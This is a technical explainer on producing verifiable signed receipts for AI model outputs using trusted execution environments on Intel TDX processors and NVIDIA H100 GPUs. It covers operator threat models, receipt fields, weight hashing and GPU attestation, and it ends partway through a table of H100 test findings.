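# Signing AI model outputs with trusted CPU and GPU hardware

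## What a signed model output is and why the operator must not hold the key

A signed model output is an answer from an AI model together with a digital signature over a short statement about it, such as which model wrote the answer and what the input was. The signed statement is called a receipt. Anyone with the right public key can check that nobody has altered the receipt since it was signed, but whether it was true in the first place depends on who could use the signing key. A company that runs an AI service usually controls the whole machine, so if it also holds the key, it can sign anything. Recent server processors and GPUs can run software in a sealed-off area that the machine's owner cannot read or change, and they can give outsiders signed evidence of what is running there. Software in that area can hold the key instead of the company.

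Customers want such receipts because they pay for a named model but see only the text that comes back. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 187 academic papers that had used "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to forward requests to models such as GPT-5 but don't document the route. Eleven of the 24 endpoints they tested failed a check of the model's identity. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

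Auditors have a related problem, since a safety test means little if the company then serves a different model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which every reply carries signed evidence tying it to a model, a prompt and an audit score. The user can take that evidence to a regulator. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the same kind of hardware to funding decisions.

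Governments may also want signed outputs to help verify treaties on AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say that one of a treaty's basic tasks is to verify that models and their outputs were produced as the parties claim. Within one country, a cloud provider might vouch for this, but Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that rival states may have nobody they would all trust with that much access. Treaties also raise the question of whether a data centre did other work that it never declared, which receipts cannot settle. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this by recording all the traffic in and out.

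### The parties and what each might fake

The model owner trained the model and knows which weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are the real ones. The operator runs the servers and the serving software. The user sends prompts and reads answers. The verifier checks a receipt, and may be the user, an auditor or a regulator. One company can fill two of these roles, as when a laboratory serves its own model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for AI services on protected hardware, assumes that the parties do not trust one another, but its main concern is keeping weights and prompts secret. A receipt relies on the same hardware for assurance that nobody tampered with the computation.

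The operator has the most to gain from faking outputs and the best means of doing it. It might serve a cheaper model than the one it bills for. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of a provider that sells Llama-3.1-405B but runs the 70-billion-parameter version, or runs a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and so needs less memory. They add that the motive can be innocent, since a provider may reroute requests because the right model is overloaded. The operator might also edit the model's answer, deny an answer that did harm, or make up an answer, such as a polite refusal to show a regulator who asks how the model handles dangerous requests.

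The other parties might also be dishonest. A user might make up an outrageous answer and attribute it to the model, or show a real answer but hide the prompt that led to it. A model owner might give one set of weights to the auditor and another to the operator. A verifier who is a business rival or a hostile state might falsely claim that good evidence failed the check, which is one reason any third party should be able to repeat it.

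### What the operator's own signature proves

The simplest scheme needs no special hardware, only a hash function and a digital signature scheme. A hash function turns data of any size into a short, fixed-length string, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. Changing one letter of the data produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the data. A digital signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The private key sk turns a message m into a signature σ = Sign(sk, m), and anyone with the public key pk can run Verify(pk, m, σ), which accepts only if the holder of sk signed exactly m.

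If the operator makes a key pair, puts the public key on its website and signs a receipt for every answer, nobody can alter an answer on its way to the user without the signature check failing. Users can't pass off an invented answer as the operator's, and the operator can't disown an answer it signed unless it claims that somebody stole its key. If the operator lies in a receipt and the lie is discovered, the customer has a signed record of it.

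Suppose the operator sells access to a 70-billion-parameter model but runs one with 8 billion parameters. It cuts a sentence from the small model's answer, writes the large model's name and hash into the receipt, and signs. The signature verifies, as it would if the operator had typed the answer by hand, because verification shows only that the holder of the private key approved these bytes. Nobody has checked the operator's claim about how they were produced.

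The text of an output sometimes reveals that the operator has substituted a very different model, but subtle substitutions are much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the outputs of four full-precision models from those of their 8-bit copies, and accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than chance. They also describe how an operator could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

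Methods that pool many answers do better. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) the number of queries needed is

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq),

where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that a substituted answer gives itself away, and δ is the chance of missing the cheat that the auditor will accept. The formula follows from the probability of seeing nothing suspicious in m queries, (1 − εq)^m, which is roughly e^(−εqm). With a 4-bit copy of a small model in place of the 16-bit original, the best test prompts gave q = 0.42, so at ε = 0.1 the auditor needs about 72 queries. On less revealing prompts q fell to 0.06, and the test could not separate the cheat from its own false alarms.

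*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the further problem that honest operators also differ in their settings. Its audit uses 200 requests and a local copy of the model. When one request in ten went to a substitute model, the audit detected the substitution with probability at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 test settings, but never detected it in one of the other three. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every honest endpoint.

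Statistical tests can provide evidence against a service over dozens or hundreds of requests, but they cannot verify a particular answer. A customer in dispute with an operator, or a regulator investigating a single incident, often has only one answer to examine.

### Taking the key out of the operator's hands

The remedy is to put the signing key where the operator cannot use it freely. A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates memory and execution on a chip so that the host's software, including its operating system, cannot read or change them. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) includes this hardware and its ability to prove what it is running in the definition of confidential computing. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a CPU's TEE. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. If software in a confidential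 virtual machine creates the signing key there and never sends it out, the operator can switch off the machine or disconnect it from the network but cannot read the key.

The verifier can't see any of this from outside, so the chip has to supply evidence. When the confidential virtual machine starts, the hardware records a measurement, a hash of the software it loads. An attestation is a statement of such measurements, signed with an attestation key rooted in the chip. It lets someone remote learn what software a machine is running without taking the operator's word for it. For a CPU's TEE, this signed attestation is called the quote. With TDX, according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide, the virtual machine first requests a report on itself from the hardware. A separate protected program then confirms that the report comes from the same host and signs it with a private key backed by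 Intel's certificates.

Three further pieces make the quote usable:

- Report data is a small field in the quote that software inside the TEE can fill. In TDX it is 64 bytes long, according to the IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), enough for a hash of the software's public key. It ties the key to the measured software.
- A nonce is a fresh random number that the verifier picks and expects to find in the evidence. Without it, the operator could replay an old quote from a day when the machine was running the right software.
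- A reference value is the published hash that a measurement ought to match. A measurement alone is a string of digits, and the verifier needs to know which string belongs to the approved software.

The hardware holds an attestation key, used to certify which software is running, and that software holds a separate signing key, used to sign the model's answers. (The protocol of Schnabl and colleagues needs no signing key because it obtains a new hardware attestation with every reply.) The operator must be unable to extract either key. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet standards body's general account of attestation, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, warns that a device's owner must often have no access to the attestation keys, because an owner who has them can forge evidence. In an AI service, the device's owner is often the operator, whose claims are the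 ones in doubt.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE. That assumption is right here too, but it is demanding, since the operator may have the server in its own building and can physically tamper with it. The verifier no longer has to trust the operator, but must still trust the chip makers and whoever wrote and inspected the software in the TEE. For most customers that is a good trade, because Intel has little reason to help a reseller pass off a small model as a large one. Two rival states might see it differently if one of them makes the chips.

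### The chain of claims

A receipt that deserves belief rests on six claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What the operator could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| This key signed | A signature that verifies under the public key | Alter the receipt or disown it |
| The key lives in this code | A quote with the code's measurement, and a hash of the public key in its report data | Sign with a key of its own |
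| The code ran on genuine chips | Signatures on the CPU's and GPU's attestations that lead back to the chip makers | Imitate a TEE in ordinary software and report any measurement it likes |
| It loaded these weights | A hash of the weights that the measured code computes and that matches a reference value | Load a cheaper model into approved code |
| It received this input | A hash of the prompt in the signed receipt | Pair a real answer with a different question |
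| It returned this output | A hash of the answer in the same receipt | Edit the answer on its way out |

A quote shows that software with a certain measurement placed a certain hash in the report data. It does not show that the software made the key itself or kept it secret. A program that accepts a key from the operator and copies its hash into the report data would get an equally valid quote. To rule this out, somebody has to read the source code, and the verifier has to know that the measurement belongs to that code.

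The claim about the weights needs separate evidence because the program inside the TEE may be a generic loader that can run many different models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend. A valid quote for such a loader doesn't show which model it loaded. The loader must therefore hash the weights as it reads them and include the hash in the evidence. Like the claims about the input and output, this claim comes from software, and the hardware makes it credible only by showing which software made it.

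*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) divides the work similarly. Its TEE hashes the weights once at startup and signs that hash. Before the computation, it signs a commitment to the private inputs. Afterwards, it signs a proof of inference that links the weight hash and the input commitment to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the output.

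### One prompt, one answer

In an example that involves every link, a user sends one prompt to a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model and gets back an answer of 400 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and compute their hash, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on the operator for the reference value.

The server has an Intel processor with TDX and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. At 16 bits per weight the model would need 140 gigabytes, but a standard H100 has only 80, so the operator has promised the 8-bit version that the model owner publishes, which takes about 70. The serving software runs in a confidential virtual machine on the processor. The GPU runs in confidential-computing mode, which closes its memory to the host and encrypts its traffic with the virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance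 on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same pairing on newer GPUs, where a verifier checks a TDX quote together with an attestation report from the GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the overhead of the encrypted link at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for one with 70 billion, the size of this model.

The user's software sends the prompt and a nonce over an encrypted connection that ends inside the confidential virtual machine. The model generates its 400 tokens on the GPU, and the software in the virtual machine signs a receipt and returns it with the answer. The operator has full control of the host throughout, and it has a motive to swap in a 4-bit copy of the model. The copy would need only about 35 gigabytes, leaving half the GPU's memory free for other paying customers, and the user could not detect the swap from one answer.

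## What the signed statement should say and how it names the model

If a receipt contains only hashes of the prompt, the answer and the weights, the operator can still cheat. The operator could add a hidden instruction to the prompt, run the prompt several times and deliver the answer it likes best, or present an old receipt as new. The receipt needs more fields to prevent this.

Two proposals to the IETF, the internet standards body, list such fields. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) defines a receipt for a single answer from a model in a TEE. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) covers everything from the training data to the answer. Both are Internet-Drafts, working papers that anyone can submit and that expire after six months. Sharif's expired on 2 October 2026. The first version of AIR, from March 2026, has also expired, but a July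 revision is valid until 6 January 2027.

### The prompt, the answer and the context

The request hash and the response hash tie an answer to its question. The user has both texts and can recompute the hashes if the request hash covers the exact bytes the user sent. Before the model runs, the serving software puts the operator's system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps some retrieved documents in front of the user's text. A tokenizer then converts the whole text into the numbers that the model takes as input. Tsyrulnikov warns that the hashed request may differ from what the model processed. For example, the request hash still matches if the operator, to save computing time, adds an instruction to answer in under 100 words.

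The remedy is to hash each part of the context separately. Tsyrulnikov lists hashes of the system prompt, retrieved text and tool calls as candidates for a later version of AIR. Another candidate is a hash of the previous receipt, which would link each turn of a conversation to the one before. An operator can publish the hash of its system prompt without revealing the text. Users can then see whether the prompt changed between two answers, and an auditor who has the text can check that it matches the hash. The statement should also include a hash of the tokenizer, because the same weights give different answers if the tokenizer converts the text to different numbers.

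The signed statement could also list the sampling settings. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software draws one. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and other settings restrict the choice of tokens or the length of the answer. An operator could save money by setting a lower length limit than the customer asked for, or serve the public at a different temperature from the one used in its safety audit. AIR has no fields for these settings yet, and Tsyrulnikov expects them to add only limited value. A verifier could reject a receipt that lists the wrong settings, but it could not rerun the prompt to confirm that the software applied the listed settings, because GPUs in production don't give bit-for-bit identical results each time.

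Hashes can also reveal short texts. If the answer was either "yes" or "no", anyone with the receipt can hash both words and see which one matches. Tsyrulnikov suggests hashing a secret value along with the text and gives the nonce as an example, but the receipt includes the nonce, so anyone who has the receipt can still test guesses. A separate random value, known only to the user and the software in the TEE, would work. The user would have to give it to any verifier who needs to recompute the hash.

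### Replays, reruns and missing receipts

A nonce shows that the receipt was made after the request, but only if the party checking the receipt chose the nonce. Tsyrulnikov notes that a nonce from the serving software gives no protection against replay. Sharif's format includes a unique value for each request, but the consumer only checks it against values it has seen before. The value is therefore closer to AIR's receipt identifier, 16 random bytes that let a verifier spot duplicates if it keeps a list. Even a nonce chosen by the checking party proves only to that party that the receipt is fresh, because an auditor who arrives a year later can't know when the nonce was chosen.

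The timestamp doesn't help that auditor much, since it comes from the signing software's clock. On Nitro, Amazon's TEE, that is the host's clock. For independent evidence of time, Tsyrulnikov points to an outside log that countersigns receipts as they arrive.

Reruns are harder to stop. The operator could run a regulator's prompt twenty times and hand over the mildest answer with a valid receipt. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that verifiers publish nonces that expire, which limits how long an operator can keep trying. A stricter rule would have the software in the TEE refuse any nonce it has already used, but the software would need to keep a record of used nonces across restarts.

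Sequence numbers can help reveal receipts that the operator withholds. If an auditor receives numbers 500 to 520 without 511, a receipt is missing. In AIR, the number is informational only and resets whenever the software restarts. Even an unbroken series doesn't show that the operator handed over every receipt, because the operator may have withheld the last ones. To ensure a complete record, an auditor needs a further rule, such as requiring users to refuse any answer whose receipt is not yet in a log.

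### Which claims the verifier can check

AIR has 16 required claims and two optional ones. The signature covers all 18, but it shows only that the software made them. Tsyrulnikov sorts the claims by what a verifier could use to confirm them. For 12 of them, the verifier has to trust the software, and four of those 12 are labels that someone typed into a configuration file.

| Basis of the claim | AIR claims |
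|---|---|
| A label from the operator or the software's configuration | Issuer, model name, model version, policy version |
| A report by the software about itself | Time, receipt identifier, sequence number, running time, peak memory, security mode, format of the receipt, method of hashing the model |
| A value that an outsider can recompute or compare | Request hash, response hash, model hash, nonce |
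| A value that the verifier can compare with the CPU's quote | Hash of the quote, measurements |

The model's name is therefore no evidence of which model ran, and only the model hash can expose a substitute. The software copies the measurements into the receipt, so they are not hardware evidence on their own, and the verifier has to compare them with the quote.

The receipt links to the quote through a SHA-256 hash of the quote's raw bytes, excluding the accompanying certificates. The receipt counts as evidence of a TEE only if the same quote also attests the signing key. The quote is usually generated when the software starts, so it doesn't show when a particular answer was written. Whether to get a new quote for every answer or reuse a signing key is a separate design choice.

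AIR has no field for evidence from a GPU. A server with an H100 can issue AIR receipts, but they cover only the CPU side, and Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting one as evidence that the GPU was in confidential-computing mode. This is a serious gap for large language models, since the GPU does nearly all the computation. Verifiers must reject any receipt with a claim they don't recognise, which stops attackers from adding claims but also means that GPU evidence has to wait for a new version of the format.

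The software also lags behind the specification. Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, has a working implementation, which the March version called "deployment-validated" and the July version calls a demonstration. The implementation ties the signing key and the receipt to a single attestation on Nitro but still splits them between two documents on TDX, so under the draft's rules its TDX receipts don't establish that they came from a TEE.

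Sharif's format has a place for a hardware quote, with an H100 as the example, in a record that the provider signs when it deploys a model. However, the provider's root key is at the top of the chain, and Sharif acknowledges that an attacker with that key could forge everything beneath it. When the provider is the suspect, the scheme has the same weakness as an ordinary operator signature, unless the verifier ignores the provider's keys and relies on the hardware quote.

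### Proving one answer or a whole conversation

Academic researchers have instead started by defining what an attestation about a model should prove. In *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) ran a small image classifier inside SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. After a 32-second startup, 100 classifications took 70 milliseconds and the attestation took another 6.6 milliseconds. *Laminator* (2024) turned this into a general framework. Its input-model-output attestation signs the hashes h(M), h(I) and h(O) of a model, an input and an output, along with the assertion that O = M(I). Everything had to run inside the SGX program, which rules out GPUs and so, in practice, large language models.

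Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the approach to language models on TDX and an H100. For a single inference, they define the property as

r = M(T(q)),

where q is the query, T the tokenizer, M the model and r the response. The evidence consists of h(q), h(T), h(M) and h(r), plus an attestation token from the GPU. For a query within a conversation the property becomes

r = M(T(H′ ‖ q)),

where H′ is the list of earlier queries and responses and ‖ means joining texts end to end. The evidence then also includes a hash of the whole history, with the new query and response at the end. If the operator drops an awkward earlier turn, the history hash no longer matches the user's copy of the chat.

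Neither definition includes sampling settings. The equations treat the model as a function with one output for each input, but at any temperature above zero the same input can produce different outputs. Two answers drawn at different temperatures would satisfy either definition equally well, so a receipt based on either one should also record the sampling settings.

These measurements reach the verifier through the quote's report data. The software joins the name of the operation, the verifier's challenge, and the hashes of the inputs and outputs, and passes the result to the TDX hardware as report data. The four SHA-256 hashes for a single inference take 128 bytes, but the report data field holds only 64. An implementation therefore has to hash the joined list, put the result in the field, and send the list with the quote so the verifier can recompute the hash.

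For one prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, the run took 14.5 seconds without the proof and 43.3 with it. Hashing the model's 15 GB of weights took about 27 of the extra seconds, and the CPU and GPU attestations took less than one. For a session of 50 prompts, the proof raised the total only from 227 to 256 seconds, because the system hashed the weights once for the whole session. The overhead was 11.4% of the total time, slightly above the 11% limit in the paper's abstract. For the two smaller models, it was 3.8% and 6.7%. Single-prompt runs are normal for receipts, since each answer needs its own, though Chantasantitam and colleagues call them uncommon. Builders can avoid rehashing the weights for every receipt by hashing them when they load and reusing the result.

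They also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches every possible run of a protocol for a successful attack. Tamarin confirmed that, against an attacker who controls the host and the network, the keys stay secret, an accepted quote comes from Intel's quoting program, and the output in it results from the requested operation on the stated inputs. This is useful evidence about the design, but the model assumes that the software in the TEE is correct and treats the CPU and GPU as one trusted unit. The published rules also let the verifier accept a quote only if the honest quoting step has left an internal record of it. The simulated attacker therefore cannot present a quote from anywhere else, so the authenticity result follows largely from how the rules are written.

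The threat model leaves out denial of service, side channels (leaks through timing or memory access patterns) and physical attacks, such as tapping the memory bus or swapping the GPU. The operator could carry out any of these attacks.

### Hashing the weights

A large model usually comes as a dozen or more files, so the parties must agree on exactly what to hash. AIR has three methods. The simplest hashes a single file. Another joins the files in filename order and hashes the result, which leaves no record of where one file ends and the next begins. The third hashes a manifest, a list of the files with the hash of each. A manifest is the best choice for most models because it can include the tokenizer and configuration files, and a mismatch shows which file is wrong. *Laminator* also uses a manifest, so that a single short hash can stand for a large directory.

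A hash tree, or Merkle tree, makes it possible to check one chunk of the weights without the rest. The software cuts the weights into chunks, hashes each chunk, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains, the root. Sharif proposes one chunk per layer for models too large to hash in one go. With 140 GB of weights in 1 MB chunks, there are 140,000 hashes at the bottom and 18 levels above them, so anyone with the root can check one chunk with 18 further hashes. Whoever publishes the root must also publish the chunk size and order, since changing either changes the root.

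How long the hashing takes depends on the speed of the hash function. In the March version of AIR, Tsyrulnikov reported 3.227 microseconds for 4 KB of data with SHA-256 on an Amazon server. That is 4,096 bytes / 3.227 μs, or about 1.27 GB per second. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight,

140 GB / 1.27 GB/s ≈ 110 seconds.

The 8-bit version in the running example takes 55 seconds to hash. The prototype of Chantasantitam and colleagues was slower. It hashed 15 GB in 27 seconds, or 0.55 GB per second, and would need over four minutes for 140 GB. Extra processor cores don't speed up a single SHA-256 hash, because SHA-256 processes its input in order, but they can hash the parts of a tree in parallel. Sixteen cores could in principle hash 140 GB this way in 7 seconds, but the storage would have to deliver 20 GB per second.

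For a server that runs for weeks, two minutes at startup hardly matters. Once the software has the model hash, each receipt adds very little overhead. Tsyrulnikov estimated about 37 microseconds of cryptography for a 1 KB request and a 4 KB response, and the test receipt was 599 bytes long.

### Changes between check and use

A correct hash doesn't show which model produced an output if the operator can change the weights after the software computes it. The operator controls the disk, even when the software that reads it runs in a TEE. If that software reads a file once to hash it and again to load it, the operator can supply the genuine weights the first time and a cheaper model the second. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack.

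The defence is to read the file once, hash the bytes on their way into protected memory, and run the model only from that copy. *Laminator* does this by replacing Python's standard function for opening files with one that hashes while it reads. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) describe the attack at length in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, but their sample loader for PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, is still vulnerable to it because it reads the file to hash it and then opens it again to load the model.

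Memory mapping creates the same problem less visibly. With this technique a file looks to the program as if it were in memory, but the operating system fetches each part from disk when the program needs it, and may fetch it again later. Chantasantitam and colleagues had to deal with this for training data, which is often too big for memory and which training software reads in random order. They hash each record dᵢ together with its position i at the moment of use, and multiply the results:

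MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n),

with the arithmetic done in a finite field defined by a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so random reading doesn't change the hash, while the positions reveal whether somebody has swapped two records. It costs about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record and requires the program to read every record exactly once. A language model uses its weights again for every token, so if they have to stay on disk, a hash tree is a better fit, because the software can recheck each chunk whenever it reads it. It is simpler to turn memory mapping off and load everything.

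The weights then move from the CPU to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara point out that an attacker with access to the connection or to GPU memory could alter them after the CPU has checked them. They propose hashing on the GPU instead, where the model will run. They say hashing 100 GB takes several minutes on a CPU and seconds on a GPU. At the 32 GB per second they give for the link between host and GPU, just moving 140 GB takes at least 4.4 seconds.

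Speed is the weaker reason to hash the weights on the GPU, because the server hashes only at startup. The security argument depends on whether the verifier can trust the GPU's result, and Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation of their method as a future feature that awaits new Intel technology. On an H100 in confidential-computing mode, the encrypted link already protects the weights in transit, and the closed GPU memory protects them after arrival. Hashing on the CPU is then enough, as long as the verifier also has evidence that the GPU was in that mode.

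### A completed receipt

The receipt for the running example takes most of its fields from AIR and adds the context, the sampling settings and the GPU evidence. It needs its own format name because an AIR verifier would reject the additions. The software should write the fields in a fixed order and encoding, as AIR requires, so that the same claims always produce the same bytes. Decimal numbers are safest written as text. *Laminator* bans them in any other form because two programs may round them differently.

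| Field | Value in the example | How the verifier can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Name and version of the receipt format | Exact match |
| Receipt identifier | 16 random bytes | Compare with earlier receipts |
| Nonce | 32 random bytes from the user's software | The user compares it with the original |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 10:15:02 UTC | The user compares it with a local clock |
| Sequence number | 18,204 | Look for gaps between receipts |
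| Request hash | SHA-256 of the prompt as sent | Recompute from the prompt |
| System prompt hash | SHA-256 of the operator's instructions | Compare with other receipts or the disclosed text |
| History hash | SHA-256 of an empty list, as this is the first turn | Recompute from the chat |
| Response hash | SHA-256 of the 400-token answer | Recompute from the answer |
| Model hash | SHA-256 of a manifest of the 8-bit weight files, tokenizer and configuration | Recompute from the files that the model owner publishes |
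| Sampling settings | Temperature "0.7", limit of 1,024 tokens | Compare with the request |
| Reason for ending | The model finished by itself | None beyond trust in the software |
| CPU evidence | SHA-256 of the TDX quote | Obtain the quote, hash it and verify it |
| GPU evidence | SHA-256 of the H100's attestation report | Obtain the report, hash it and verify it |
| Signature | 64 bytes over all the fields above | Verify with the public key that the quote vouches for |

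If the operator now loads its 4-bit copy, the loader hashes 35 GB of different files, and the user sees that the manifest hash doesn't match the published model's. To make the loader write the expected hash, the operator would have to alter it, which would change the measurement in the quote. The operator could still look for an option in the approved software that shrinks the weights after hashing them, which a hash of the files would not reveal.

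If the operator makes the 8-bit version itself, the model owner will not have published a hash for it, so the receipt needs another document linking the two sets of weights. Sharif proposes a signed record with the hashes of both versions and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. An unusually large error might indicate tampering. Chantasantitam and colleagues run the conversion inside the TEE and attest to it. For Llama-3.1-8B this took 813 seconds, about 39 seconds more than without the attestation.

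### Signing a streamed answer

Most chat services send the answer piece by piece as the model writes it, so the response hash can't be computed until the answer is complete. Sharif's solution is to hash the accumulated text and send the signature as the last event in the stream. The hash should cover only the text, not the packaging around each piece, because intermediate servers may divide the stream differently.

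If the connection breaks before the last event, the user is left with part of an answer and no signature. An operator could exploit this by cutting the connection whenever the model starts to write something embarrassing. Sharif allows for signatures on individual pieces with running hashes, but doesn't specify them. One workable method is to sign, at regular intervals, the hash of all the text so far,

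Rᵢ = SHA-256(c₁ ‖ c₂ ‖ … ‖ cᵢ),

where c₁ to cᵢ are the pieces already sent. Each signed statement should repeat the nonce and the request hash and state whether the answer is complete. Otherwise somebody could present the first half of an answer as the whole. The last running hash equals the response hash in the full receipt, so the software doesn't have to hash the text twice.

Signing each of the 400 tokens would take about 13 milliseconds of computing, at the 32 microseconds per signature that Tsyrulnikov measured, and the signatures alone would add about 25 KB to an answer of perhaps 2 KB. Signing every 50 tokens needs only eight signatures, and a user whose connection fails loses proof of at most the last 49 tokens received.

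## Signing on the CPU while an attested GPU runs the model

In the running example, the H100 runs the model and software on the Intel processor signs the receipt, which is the usual arrangement. The GPU signs only a report about itself, which lets a verifier check that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA chip with approved firmware in confidential-computing mode.

The GPU can't provide this protection alone. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential virtual machines, notes that the GPU needs a CPU that also supports confidential computing, and that attestation starts from the CPU. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, a reference design for inference services, requires the model server and any other component that can access weights, prompts or responses in plaintext to run inside the measured virtual machine. NVIDIA's rule is meant to keep this data secret, but receipts also depend on it, because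 a program that handles the answer before it is signed can usually change it.

### One request from prompt to receipt

The user's software encrypts the prompt so that it can be decrypted only with a key that exists solely in the confidential virtual machine. The operator's gateway can forward the request but can't read it. The serving software decrypts the prompt and converts it to tokens in private memory, which the processor encrypts with a key that the host never has.

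The tokens then cross PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards. The operator can tap this connection, so NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine encrypts the tokens with AES-GCM, a cipher that also attaches a tag for detecting changes. Because the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, the software puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host, the virtual machine and the GPU can all access. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext, checks the tag and decrypts the tokens into a protected region of GPU memory. The weights took the same route when the server started.

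The serving software next launches the model's kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. The launch commands also need protection as they cross PCIe. Once the GPU has computed the next token, a copy engine encrypts it and writes it to a staging buffer, and the software in the virtual machine decrypts it. This normally happens once for each of the 400 tokens. The software then converts the tokens to text, hashes the text, signs the receipt, and encrypts the text and receipt for the user.

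Sources disagree about whether the data is encrypted in GPU memory. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source system that serves a language model from a TDX virtual machine and an H100, assumes that it is. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) write in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the data has to be in plaintext there for the GPU to work on it, and that a firewall keeps the host out. A builder should plan for plaintext. To read it, an attacker would have to open the chip's package and probe the memory inside. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and they leave such attacks out of their threat model.

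### How the GPU proves what it is

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how confidential-computing mode works. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest. They traced the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their test machine had H100s and AMD processors with SEV-SNP.

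The GPU contains several small processors that start in a fixed order. On some boards, a separate security controller starts first. The Foundation Security Processor starts next, then the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, and finally SEC2, which handles security tasks. Each piece of firmware must have a valid NVIDIA signature before it can run. The GSP's firmware needs this check because it comes with the driver and passes through unprotected memory, where the operator could change it. The handover from the GSP to SEC2 takes place inside the chip, and Gu and colleagues know of it only from an NVIDIA engineer's forum post.

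NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, so different firmware leads to a different key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and four further certificates lead from there to NVIDIA:

| Certificate | What it covers | Where the verifier gets it |
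|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs the GPU's report | The GPU |
| Device identity | This particular GPU | The GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's authority that certifies individual GPUs | The driver |
| Model | The next authority up, for a GPU model | The driver |
| Root | NVIDIA itself | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

The substitution in the last row prevents a dishonest driver from supplying a false root. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.

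The attestation report holds 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. Another block gives the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the report also includes the nonce, and the entire report is signed with the attestation key. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares the measurements with them. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU fails attestation.

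When everything matches, software in the virtual machine can set the GPU to "ready". *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, reports tests of TDX and an H100 on Google Cloud in which the GPU accepted no work until this happened. The GPU's attestation report doesn't record the ready state, though. Whether the software checked the GPU before setting that state depends on the code in the virtual machine, which only the CPU's quote covers.

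The driver and the GSP also agree on a shared secret, using a standard protocol for authenticating devices called SPDM. From this they derive the session keys that protect traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The GSP and SEC2 have six keys each, and each of the eight copy engines has four, which makes

6 + 6 + 8 × 4 = 44 keys.

CENSUS counted the same number in use. Traffic to the GPU and traffic from it have separate keys, and a counter that advances with each message prevents the operator from replaying old ciphertext.

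The session also limits what the operator can do after attestation. NVIDIA explains in its operations guide that the GPU won't start a new session without a reset that erases its memory. Gu and colleagues add that a change to the confidential-computing setting takes effect only after a reset, so the operator can't turn off the protection mid-conversation and keep the model loaded. One GPU report at startup can cover many receipts, as long as the serving software stops signing if it loses the session and rechecks the GPU and weights before resuming.

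### What the H100 tests found

Gu and colleagues first tested the firewall. From the host, they read all 16 megabytes of the GPU's control registers four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential-computing mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't published what those 1,042 locations do, so an outsider can't tell whether they are harmless.

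They then examined six routes by which data or commands pass between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Route | Finding |
|---|---|
| Management commands to the GSP | Contents encrypted, but queue positions and message headers exposed and open to change |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents encrypted, but timing distinguishes large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | Contents encrypted, and the host can see only when a new fault arrives |
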